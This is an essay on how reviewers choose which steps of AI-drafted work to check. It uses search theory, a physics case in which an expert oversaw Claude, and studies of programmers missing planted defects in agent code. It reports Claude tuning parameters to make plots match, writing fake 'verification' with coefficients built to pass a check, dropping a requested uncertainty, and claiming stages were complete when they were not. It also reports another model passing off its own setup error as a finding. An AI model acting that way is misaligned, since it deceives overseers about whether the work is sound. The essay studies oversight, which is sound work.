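# Errors in the steps reviewers leave unchecked when they oversee AI-drafted technical work

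## Why reviewers check some steps and not others

People use AI systems to draft technical work such as engineering estimates, computer programs and mathematical proofs. Someone usually reviews the draft before anyone relies on it, but they usually can't check all of it with the same care. Reviewers therefore read closely the parts that seem to decide the result, and skim or skip the rest. Auditors and journal referees worked this way long before AI, but an AI system can produce in minutes a draft that takes hours to read. As people hand over more of the writing, choosing what to read becomes a larger part of their job. Whether they choose well depends on how many errors are in the parts that get little attention, and on how often one of those parts turns out to affect the result.

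### A short calculation and its steps

Take an invented case. A clinic keeps vaccines in a refrigerator and wants a battery that can run it through a power cut. The clinic's technician asks an AI model which battery to buy, and the model answers in eight lines:

1. The refrigerator draws 150 watts on average.
2. The longest power cut on record in the district lasted 10 hours.
3. The refrigerator therefore needs 150 × 10 = 1,500 watt-hours.
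4. A battery of this type can safely give up 80% of its capacity.
5. The inverter, which turns battery current into mains current, passes on 90% of the energy.
6. The capacity must therefore be at least 1,500 / (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2,083 watt-hours.
7. The supplier's 2,400 watt-hour battery is big enough.
8. That battery weighs 24 kilograms.

A *step* is any part of a piece of work that a reviewer can check separately. Here each line is a step. Elsewhere a step may be a function in a program, a citation, or a lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one). A step is *load-bearing* if an error in it would change the conclusion or make the result unsafe to use.

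The technician has to guess which steps are load-bearing. Suppose the technician looks up the refrigerator's power draw, redoes the arithmetic in steps 3 and 6, glances at the rest and orders the battery. *Routine steps* are those the technician judged not to be load-bearing, even if that judgement was wrong. The *unchecked remainder* is everything the technician skipped or only skimmed. The two are mostly the same, though a reviewer in a hurry may also skip a step that looks important. An *escaped error* is one still in the draft when the technician approves it.

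A dependency graph, which is a drawing of which steps use which, helps with the guessing:

```
1 power draw ----+
                 +--> 3 energy needed --+
2 longest cut ---+                      |

+--> 6 capacity --> 7 which battery --> 8 weight
4 usable share -------------------------+
5 inverter loss ------------------------+
```

An error in one step carries over to the steps its arrows lead to. A wrong figure in step 1 makes steps 3 and 6 wrong, and perhaps the choice of battery too. No arrow leaves step 8, so a wrong weight there affects no other step, and a technician who wants to know which battery to buy has a good reason not to check it.

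The graph alone can't show whether an error in step 5 would change the outcome, because the battery has some spare capacity. If the inverter actually passes on 85% of the energy, the clinic needs 2,206 watt-hours, which the battery can still supply. At 75%, the clinic needs 2,500 watt-hours, which is more than the battery can supply, and the vaccines spoil. Anyone who calls step 5 routine is therefore also guessing how large the error is likely to be.

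The graph can also grow after the review, so a step's importance depends partly on work that nobody has done yet. A month later, a contractor decides to hang the battery on the wall, reads in the draft that it weighs 24 kilograms, and fits a bracket that holds 30. The battery actually weighs 42 kilograms, because the model swapped the digits. Step 8 was unimportant when the technician approved the draft, and a closer look at the eight lines would not have shown otherwise. It became important when the contractor relied on the weight to choose a bracket.

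### Where the errors are, and which of them matter

People who worry about unchecked steps, and people who dismiss the worry, often confuse three quantities. The first is the chance that any one routine step is wrong. The second is the share of all errors escaping review that are in routine steps. The third is the share of those escaped routine-step errors that affect the conclusion. Any of the three can be high while the others are low.

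Suppose a draft has 20 steps. Four look central, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The reviewer checks all four and catches 80% of their errors. The other 16 look routine, and each has a 3% chance of being wrong. The reviewer checks none of these. The draft's conclusion depends on all four central steps and on one in ten of the routine steps, but the reviewer cannot tell which routine ones. The table gives the average number of errors per draft.

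| Steps | Errors in the draft | Errors after review | Load-bearing errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 that look central | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 16 that look routine | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| All 20 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.088 |

Review reduces the expected number of errors from 0.68 to 0.52, and 92% of the remaining errors are in steps the reviewer took for routine. These steps are individually more reliable than the central ones, but they account for so many of the errors because there are many of them and the reviewer didn't check them. Nine in ten of these errors are harmless, but the rest make up about 55% of the remaining load-bearing errors.

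The same table shows that choosing steps by apparent importance works much better than choosing them at random, even when the reviewer's sense of importance is fallible. The check removed only a quarter of all errors but nearly two thirds of the load-bearing ones, which fell from 0.248 to 0.088. If the reviewer had chosen four steps at random and checked them equally well, about 0.21 load-bearing errors would have remained.

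The 55% figure is also quite sensitive to two quantities a reviewer seldom knows. If one routine step in four is load-bearing, the routine steps hold 75% of the remaining load-bearing errors. If the reviewer catches 40% of the errors in the central steps instead of 80%, the routine steps' share drops to 29%, and most of the remaining load-bearing errors are in the central steps the reviewer checked.

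### How to divide limited checking time

Search theory, a branch of mathematics from the Second World War, explains why a reviewer who leaves 16 of 20 steps unread may not be careless. It grew out of the work of the mathematician Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group (Richardson, *Search Theory*, 1986). Searchers later used it to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. Its central problem is how to spread a limited amount of searching over places that are not equally likely to contain the target (Koopman 1957). A reviewer faces the same problem, with errors as the targets and steps as the places to search.

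Let a step be wrong with probability p, and let L be the loss if the error escapes. For a step that may or may not be load-bearing, L is an average over both possibilities. Suppose that t minutes of checking find an error that is there with probability

1 − exp(−t/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find such an error. The formula follows from the assumption that each further minute gives the same chance of finding an error that the reviewer has so far missed. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it for a ship on a random course, which keeps crossing water it has already covered. Rereading a derivation is not so different.

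After t minutes the expected loss left in the step is pL·exp(−t/κ). One more minute reduces it at the rate (pL/κ)·exp(−t/κ), which shrinks as the checking goes on. A reviewer who wants the most from a limited stretch of time should spend the next minute wherever that rate is highest. (Assume for now that κ is the same for every step.) Time on the worst step brings its rate down until it is level with the next worst, then both come down together, and so on. When time runs out, every step that received any attention has the same expected loss left in it. Call that loss θ. Then pL·exp(−t/κ) = θ, and solving for the time gives

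t = κ ln(pL/θ) where pL is greater than θ, and t = 0 everywhere else.

So θ is also the threshold for checking a step. A step whose expected loss starts below θ gets no time, and a step that starts above it gets just enough to bring its expected loss down to θ. If the time budget is fixed, θ is the value that makes the times spent on all the steps add up to the budget. A reviewer who can always buy more time should stop when θ equals κ times the price of a minute.

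The best way to divide search effort can leave some places unsearched, which people tend to find surprising. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, works through Koopman's simplest case, with two regions, and finds a level below which one region should get no effort and the other should get all of it. In Braga's numerical example, a target is in one of four squares of sea, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and there are two hours to search. Dividing the time evenly finds the target 39% of the time, and spending it all on the likeliest square finds it 35% of the time. Leaving out the least likely square and dividing the time among the others in proportion to their probabilities raises this to 45%. Koopman's formula does slightly better (45.6%) by giving half the time to the first square, 35% to the second, 15% to the third and none to the fourth. After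 that search, each of the first three squares still has a 14.8% chance of holding a target that the searcher missed, which is higher than the fourth square's original 10%.

The argument applies to a draft that may have many errors as well as to a sea search with one target, because the expected losses from each error add up whether or not the errors occur together.

In the 20-step example, the reviewer caught 80% of the errors in each central step, leaving an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of a full loss per step, which equals the threshold θ. A routine step has a 3% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of being load-bearing, so its expected loss is 0.3% of a full loss, far below θ. The reviewer was therefore right to skip all sixteen routine steps. The first minute spent on one would be worthwhile only if its chance of being load-bearing exceeded one in three. The sixteen steps still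 hold 55% of the remaining load-bearing errors, because their small expected losses add up to more than those of the four central steps. Finding that most of the serious errors that escaped review were in unread steps would not, on its own, show that anyone had reviewed badly.

Adding time does not quickly change which steps get checked. As the budget grows, θ falls, and every step already being checked gets the same number of extra minutes, as *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves for the exponential law. In the example, each of the four central steps would get another 1.2κ minutes before the first routine step got any.

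All of this takes p and L as given, and the reviewer has only estimates of them. Say the reviewer underrates a step by a factor m, so that the product pL looks m times smaller than it is. The formula then gives κ ln(pL/mθ), which is κ ln m minutes too few, and the expected loss left in the step is

pL·exp(−t/κ) = mθ,

or m times what the reviewer leaves in a step that they judged correctly. If the underrated product falls below θ, the reviewer skips the step and the whole of pL stays in it, an amount between θ and mθ. It makes no difference whether the mistake was about p or about L. The battery's weight shows the second kind: the technician could have had a perfect idea of how often AI models swap digits and would still have skipped step 8, because L was close to zero until the contractor came.

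The reviewer's own calculations don't reveal such mistakes. Hong (2026) compares the chance of detection that a searcher computes from their beliefs with the true chance, which depends on where the target actually is. In his simplest example, the target is in one of two places. Suppose a reviewer knows that a draft contains one error and is 90% sure that it is in step A rather than step B. Under Koopman's rule, the first 2.2κ minutes all go to A. The reviewer then calculates, correctly given those beliefs, an 80% chance of having found the error. If the error is in B, the true chance is zero. Hong also proves that no plan can be best in terms of the true chance, since that plan would put all the effort on the target's real position, which nobody knows. The true chance does approach one given enough time, but reviewers rarely search for that long. Even then, the result holds only if the searcher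 did not rule out the right place altogether and enough searching there would find the target.

The model fits real checking badly in two ways. Extra time on a central step can help less than the formula predicts, because a reviewer who shares the misconception behind an error will miss it however long they look. Checking can also help more than the formula predicts, because one test can bear on several steps, which the model treats as separate. For example, if the technician ran the refrigerator off a borrowed battery for a night, the test would bear on steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

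### The same model for a whole draft

Koopman's rule also applies to the simpler decision of how long to check a single draft. Lijo (2026) works this out for AI-assisted work in *Counting the Bandages*. A draft is defective with probability q. Repairing a defect that the checker finds takes R minutes, and a defect the checker misses takes up c minutes of someone's time later. Because Lijo measures both checking and damage in minutes, the threshold has a simple form, q† = κ/(c − R). The best checking time is κ ln(q/q†) if q is above q†, and zero otherwise.

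If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect takes 600 minutes to sort out, the threshold q† is about 0.85%. Someone whose model errs in 10% of drafts should then spend about 12 minutes checking each one. With a better model that errs in 1%, they should spend under a minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. As long as the error rate q stays above q†, a better model saves a well-calibrated user time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with a defect. That share falls only once q drops below q† and the user stops checking.

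Trusting a model too much saves time at first but can lose more time later. Suppose a user believes that a model errs in 1% of drafts when it actually errs in 10%. The user saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets defects through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Counting the later damage, the user loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft. Underrating the same model tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust a model too little than too much, and these numbers seem to support that.

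It is less clear how much of this applies to real reviewers. The constant 0.85% depends on the exponential law and on there being at most one defect that matters, and it changed when Lijo tried other detection curves. The result about trust holds for any detection curve. A checker who believes the drafts are better than they are will check no more, and let through no fewer defects, than one who has the defect rate right. Lijo's evidence comes from an AI reviewer, not from people, and that reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing.

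Users also need evidence for their value of q. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is under 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 of its drafts on the same kind of task and find no errors in any of them. Few users are likely to have done this for the models they have stopped checking.

### What people choose to check

Under the formula, a step gets more attention when an error there is more likely, would do more harm, and is easier to find. People seem to prioritize in roughly this way when time is short. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with twelve computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had graded student work. The participants received 82 answers already marked by OpenAI's o4-mini model and had 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds per answer, to check whether the marks were right.

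Most began by marking everything themselves and comparing the results. This did not work because, as one of them complained, "You still had to read everything." Looking back on the exercise, all four groups settled on checking a subset that they judged especially important. They named unusual answers and answers with zero or full marks because they expected the AI to do worse on those, which is an estimate of p. One group wanted to find students whom an unduly harsh mark would fail, which is an estimate of L. Some chose the answers that were easiest to check. This can make sense because the threshold for checking a step is proportional to its κ, so an easy step can be worth checking when a laborious one is not. Others chose the answers that were the most fun, which the formula does not take into account.

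The workshops explored how people approach oversight and feel about it, and Faas and colleagues did not set out to measure how many wrong marks the groups caught. The guess that o4-mini tends to make mistakes at the extremes of the scale may have been correct, but if the wrong marks clustered among ordinary, half-right answers, all four groups planned to look in the wrong place.

A survey of the general public found much the same criteria. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers about whether they check what AI tools give them. Three quarters said they do at least sometimes. Some check when the topic is important or the result is for work. Others skip checking when something is unimportant, or to save time ("I'm using AI to be quick and that's an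 extra step"). These are people's own accounts of mostly everyday use, so they are weak evidence of how engineers or mathematicians behave under professional obligations.

About 11% of survey respondents said that they check a result when it looks wrong or absurd to them, or conflicts with what they already know. This habit deserves more suspicion than the others in the survey because it relies on the look of the output to estimate p. It works well for obvious errors, but when an error looks plausible, the reviewer sets p close to zero and spends no time on that step, however much harm a mistake there would do. A battery weight of 24 kilograms, for example, looks no stranger than one of 42. Kelley and colleagues point out the risk that people will skip verification just when the only errors present are ones they cannot easily spot.

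## A physics calculation drafted by Claude and checked by an expert

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a research calculation while he checked its work. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post that Anthropic published on its website in March, describes the project. Schwartz gave Claude only text prompts, and never edited a file or pasted in a calculation of his own. He chose the sort of problem he would give a second-year graduate student. He was confident he could solve it himself and he could check every step, so he was better placed to find errors than most people who review AI-drafted work.

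### The problem

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a quark, an antiquark and a gluon, each of which turns into a narrow spray of particles, or jet. The C-parameter is a number that describes the overall shape of the debris. If the total energy is Q, particle i has energy E_i, and θ_ij is the angle between particles i and j, then

C = (3/Q²) × the sum of E_i E_j sin²θ_ij over all pairs.

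For three particles, C is largest when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. Each of the three pairs then contributes 3 × (1/3)² × (3/4) = 1/4, so C = 3/4. C can exceed 3/4 only if there are at least four particles and they don't all lie in one plane.

Physicists usually calculate how often each value of C occurs by starting from the simplest process and adding corrections. This method breaks down just above 3/4, at a feature called the Sudakov shoulder. The corrections there contain powers of ln c, where c is proportional to the distance above 3/4, and these grow without limit as c approaches zero. Physicists solve this by adding up the largest terms from all the corrections at once, which they call resummation. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), does this with a factorization formula that all its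 later results depend on. The formula splits the prediction into a "hard" piece for the initial burst, one piece for each jet, and a "soft" piece for low-energy radiation.

### A professional-looking draft after three days

Claude and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, drew up a plan, which Claude broke into 102 tasks in seven stages. A first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. Because the plan was numbered, it was easy to see that Claude had done only 7 of the 14 tasks in stage 1 when it announced that it was ready for stage 2. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The project eventually went through more than 110 drafts.

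When Schwartz read the draft properly, he found that Claude "had been adjusting parameters to make plots match". The plots had seemed to confirm the equations because Claude's curves fitted the output of EVENT2, an established program that simulates collisions. At first Claude got the normalization wrong, with stray factors of 2 and badly divided histograms. The mismatch with the simulation revealed these errors, and after a few tries the curves fitted.

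A bad fit shows that something is wrong, but not where. Claude could improve the fit by correcting the error or by changing some other number, and the plot would look much the same either way. A good fit also makes the steps that produced it look correct, so a reviewer has less reason to read them.

### The error in the central formula

The worst error was in the factorization formula. Claude had copied material from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz found the error only when he reviewed a revised draft, and he admits that even he didn't spot it right away, because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm that the treatment of the jets was at fault, then fixed it by telling Claude in one prompt to derive a new jet piece from first principles.

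The published formulas make it possible to work out roughly what was at stake. Each piece depends on an energy scale that the physicist is free to choose, and a constant says how the piece changes with that scale. Real collisions don't depend on anyone's choice of scale, so the constants must satisfy

hard = jets + soft.

With five types of quark, the published values are about −28.1 for the hard piece, −40.6 for the three jets together and +12.5 for the soft piece. The equation balances because the jet and soft values add up to −28.1. Claude had probably carried over the standard jet piece, which physicists use for related measures of shape. That would give −15.7 for the three jets, making the right-hand side −3.2 instead of −28.1.

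This is one of the standard cross-checks in the field, and Schwartz had to walk Claude through these checks one at a time. Each exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Once told what to do, Claude took about five minutes per check.

The check works only if someone calculates the soft piece independently. Choosing its value to make the equation balance gives −12.5 and hides the error in the jets. Claude did something similar when Schwartz asked it to verify its formulas. It produced "verification" documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper, and in one of them it described the coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" the consistency condition. Schwartz discovered this by reading the documents and challenging Claude about them.

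### Errors in less conspicuous places

The other errors that Schwartz describes were mostly in places where a reviewer might skim.

| Error | What exposed it | Would it have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of soft radiation asserted without derivation | The set-up looked off to Schwartz, who asked for a fresh derivation | Yes, including a finding in the abstract |
| One source of uncertainty left out of the error band | The plot looked too good | The band, but not the central curve |
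| Curve adjusted to look smooth | The plot looked too good | Yes, the plotted curve |
| Factors of 2 and histogram divisions | Mismatch with the simulation | Yes, but the mismatch was visible |
| Invented coefficients in "verification" documents | Schwartz read them | Only by hiding other errors |
| Formula oversimplified in the code | Hours of debugging | Yes, if the code had produced the final curve |
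| Leftover log(4π) | Schwartz's own check, after three models had missed it | Depends on where it entered |

The soft-radiation error shows that a step's apparent importance depends on how finely a reviewer divides the work. The soft piece as a whole was plainly one of the main ingredients. The mistake, however, was in two lines of the draft, where Claude simply stated that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. The correct contribution to c is

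4ω sin²ψ / Q,

where ω is the energy of the radiation and ψ is its angle out of the plane of the three jets. Radiation within the plane therefore adds nothing, whereas Claude's version would have counted it. The abstract of the published paper presents this dependence on out-of-plane momentum as the reason the distribution drops abruptly at the shoulder. A reviewer who checked the soft calculation but took its opening lines as given would have approved the wrong answer.

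The error band differs in that its importance depends on the reader. Schwartz had asked for a band that included the uncertainty from the hard piece. Claude judged this uncertainty too large and dropped it, which made the prediction look more precise than it was. This would not have mattered to a theorist who wanted only the formula, but someone comparing the prediction with collider data could have mistaken an ordinary disagreement for a discovery. The published band includes the missing uncertainty and is about ±15–20% near the shoulder. The published curve also has a small jump at C = 3/4, which the text acknowledges. Schwartz remarks that the final plot looks similar to the faked one, so the plot's appearance was a poor guide to whether it was sound.

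A reasonable test could have missed the code error. Claude had replaced the resummed formula with a simpler one, the unresummed result multiplied by a factor that represents the resummation. A natural test is to switch the resummation off and check that the code returns the unresummed result. Doing so sets the factor to 1, so the code passes whether or not the physics is right.

Schwartz took more precautions than most reviewers would. He had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, and had GPT and Gemini check them. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude then used. But Schwartz still found a few places where all three had missed terms. One involved a standard convention that removes infinite quantities from a calculation, along with certain constants. None of the models seemed to apply it correctly, and a log(4π) was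 left over.

If three models each independently missed one error in five, all three would miss fewer than one in a hundred. But models that all misunderstand the same convention don't miss errors independently, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the calculation is right. This particular error would have changed the published curve if it multiplied a logarithm of c, but if it only shifted a constant, it might have mattered only to physicists who later extended the calculation to higher accuracy.

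### How far the case supports the worry

The most serious error in Schwartz's case was in the factorization formula, the step that anyone would have checked first. A reviewer who skipped the formula to sample the minor steps would have done worse than one who spent the whole week on it. In the 20-step example, the routine steps held most of the remaining errors that affected the result only because the reviewer was good at checking the central steps. Schwartz is an expert in the field, but he missed the error in the formula on his first reading.

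A review of the central formula alone would have missed the soft-radiation error and the misleading band. Schwartz says most of the mistakes were minor, but he doesn't count them or the steps he checked, so his account can't be used to calculate an error rate for either kind of step. It also leaves out any errors he didn't find.

A few slips survived into the January 2026 version of the paper. A quantity that describes the angle between two jets is 3 in the main text and 3/2 in an appendix. The second value is correct, and the appendix uses it to calculate the soft piece, so the result stands. The derivation of the jets' contribution also contradicts itself. It attributes the effect to motion within the plane, then states a few lines later that splittings within the plane contribute nothing. The later statement must be right, since no flat arrangement of particles can exceed 3/4, and the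 final formula agrees with it. This passage leads up to the jet piece that Schwartz had made Claude derive again. Human authors leave such slips too, and a footnote in the same paper corrects one in the denominator of a formula from an earlier publication.

No correction or criticism of the physics appears to have come out by early December 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, though Schwartz reports that other physicists are using the paper and that a follow-up project is comparing its predictions with data.

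The account covers one project with one expert, and the company that makes Claude published it. Schwartz is also optimistic about AI. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he predicted at a physics meeting that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Neither his optimism nor the publisher's involvement gives him an obvious reason to exaggerate Claude's failings, so the errors he lists are probably real. His estimate that Claude sped up his research tenfold deserves more caution.

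### What newer models do

Models have become much better at physics since then. Theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected unpublished problems that each take leading researchers about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results from September, and that GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 settled two open physics questions, according to Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026).

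Some errors that people attribute to models are in the material used to check them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts recheck answers to six sets of physics problems. For most of the audited answers originally marked wrong, the fault was in the grading, the reference solution or the question. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one set rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. People who use an answer key rarely check its solutions themselves.

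An AI that solves a well-posed problem can still make errors in a long draft, and those errors aren't always where Schwartz found the worst one. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi asked Claude for help with a problem about how disordered materials become rigid. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude's first proof had many errors but took a promising approach, which the two physicists developed into a solution.

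The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do whole tasks from its own work, such as planning research and writing short articles. An article from November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in an earlier round in October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That figure somewhat understates what models can do at Epoch, because the group had dropped a chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt.

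The example from the October round that is closest to the worry about routine steps comes from Hong and colleagues, who describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who checked the reasoning from the data to the conclusion might have found nothing wrong, because the error was in a setting that GPT-6 Astra had chosen before there were any data.

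## Programmers who were handed code with hidden defects

Schwartz could list only the errors he eventually found, but experimenters who plant errors can also count the ones people miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 programmers and a coding agent, an AI system that writes code directly into a person's files. The programmers let through 61% of the hidden defects, usually while confident that their programs were correct.

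### Six tasks, two of them with a silent defect

Each participant did six short Python tasks. For each one, a written brief described what one function had to do, and the participant had to get the agent to write it. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. Before they could move on, the code had to pass a set of supplied checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

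In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it visibly failed the checks, for instance because the function returned nothing, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two the code had a *silent defect*, an error with no visible sign such as a failed test. These defects broke a less apparent requirement or mishandled an edge case (an unusual but legitimate input), but the supplied checks still passed. Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks as well as the code. A check that included a refund would have exposed the billing defect described below.

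The 36 participants should have produced 72 results for silent defects, but one person never started their last task, which left 71.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average minutes | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 6.1 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Merges "HIIT" and "hiit", then separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 3.83 |
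| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 7.3 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 8.7 | 4.08 |

The share resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so the average of 39% is not a reliable estimate for silent defects in general. A different set of six could easily have averaged 20% or 60%.

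The hardest defect was one extra character. The function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but the agent's code compared their times with <= instead of <, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became one long class. Many programs that merge time ranges do join ranges that touch, so the faulty line may have looked ordinary even to someone who read it.

### Most people checked, but few checks could find the defect

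Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs of all 71 tasks to see how far each participant got.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Where the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 | 6 relied on the supplied checks |
| Addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 checked only in general terms |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 looked into a different risk |
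| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Resolved it | 26 | 4 failed to fix it |

Participants resolved two more defects outside this path, at least one by reading and editing the code, which brings the total to 28.

Only six of the 43 misses came from relying on the supplied checks alone. More than half came from untargeted checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

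The billing task shows why such checks can fail. The function had to turn a member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total. For a member with an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, but the agent's code would return $40 because it treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If the participant reran an example with only approved charges, the faulty code would give the right answer.

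A participant might instead have reasonably wondered whether the code handled cancellations properly, and tested an approved charge of $40 with a cancelled charge of $25. The code did handle cancellations properly, so it would return the correct $40, giving the participant one more reason to trust it. To find the defect, participants had to include a refund in a test or read the code that dealt with refunds. They also had to notice that the answer was wrong. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

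This is a problem for the search formula in the first section, in which every further minute has the same chance of finding a remaining error. Rerunning an example without refunds for an hour cannot reveal this error.

### Confidence and time

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Seeing the actual results of their first three solutions halfway through the experiment didn't make their later ratings noticeably more accurate.

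Time spent was a better guide to whether participants caught a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defects they found, so the difference doesn't show that they would have caught more by spending longer. The table of tasks gives another reason for caution, because participants spent longer on Conflicts than on Billing but caught far fewer defects in Conflicts.

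In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers could spot errors without having to fix them. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's output. The programmers judged whether each assertion was right, and half were wrong. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one. Detection therefore seems to take longer even when there is nothing to fix, though the gap is much smaller than in *Looks Fine to Me*. Some of the extra time may still come after the discovery, since people who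 thought aloud during the same kind of task often built a counterexample to confirm a suspicion.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably separated caught defects from missed ones. But participants spent more of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), which may mean they were reading or thinking.

### What happened after a visible failure

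Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that a single success undid the effect. They liken this pattern to automation complacency, the habit of checking a usually reliable system too little.

This is a striking drop, but the 11 tasks came from six people. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, with 13 defects resolved after a visible failure where the paper's overall figures imply 14. If the missing defect belongs with the 11 tasks, their resolution rate doubles to 18%.

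The 9% is also lower than the explanation predicts. In rounds where the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should fall back to about 39%. That figure is an imperfect baseline, because everyone met the three kinds of task in the same order twice, so by the second round they had all seen a visible failure. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. A larger experiment would be needed to show whether one success has this effect.

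### Did they skip the step, or not know what could fail?

A participant might miss the billing defect because they decide refunds are a minor detail and don't check them, or because they make an honest effort to check the program but don't realize refunds could go wrong. The first kind of participant needs a reason to look. Telling the second kind to check more would do little, because they need a better idea of what to look for, perhaps from an interface that lists the agent's assumptions.

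Most of the evidence suggests that participants missed defects because they didn't know what could fail. They did some extra checking in 65 of 71 tasks. In 14 of the misses, they tested a specific risk but picked the wrong one, misread the result or failed to make the repair. The second round also fits this explanation. Participants did extra checking about as often as before (91% of tasks, against 92%), but they resolved 51% of the defects, up from 28%. More of their checks were relevant to the task, and they misread the evidence once, down from four times in the first round.

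The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues also supports this, because the programmers could not skip the important step. Their only task was to judge the one assertion in front of them. One function had to list the elements that two lists share, each once. Its incorrect assertion kept repeated elements, so it would reject some correct answers. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, although 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

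The interviews suggest that people may also skip checks because they don't want to make the effort. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and hadn't seemed worth more effort. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one said they rarely look at what a coding agent is doing unless something isn't working, and another called their own lack of checking a problem of discipline. Either lack of knowledge or lack of effort could explain the 23 tasks with only general checks, since someone might ask an agent to check its own code because they don't know where the risks are or because they don't want to spend time finding out.

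Skill also appears to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, as one would expect if the hard part is knowing what could fail. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience helped. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference in either experiment.

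### Shortcuts that developers describe

People who use agents every day have more reason than laboratory participants to develop habits for reviewing an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four shortcuts for reviewing finished code, each of which could easily have let through the defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

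Some developers read the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. A plan for the billing function could have correctly specified that refunds reduce the total. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans therefore seem to get more scrutiny, although they probably also need changing more often.

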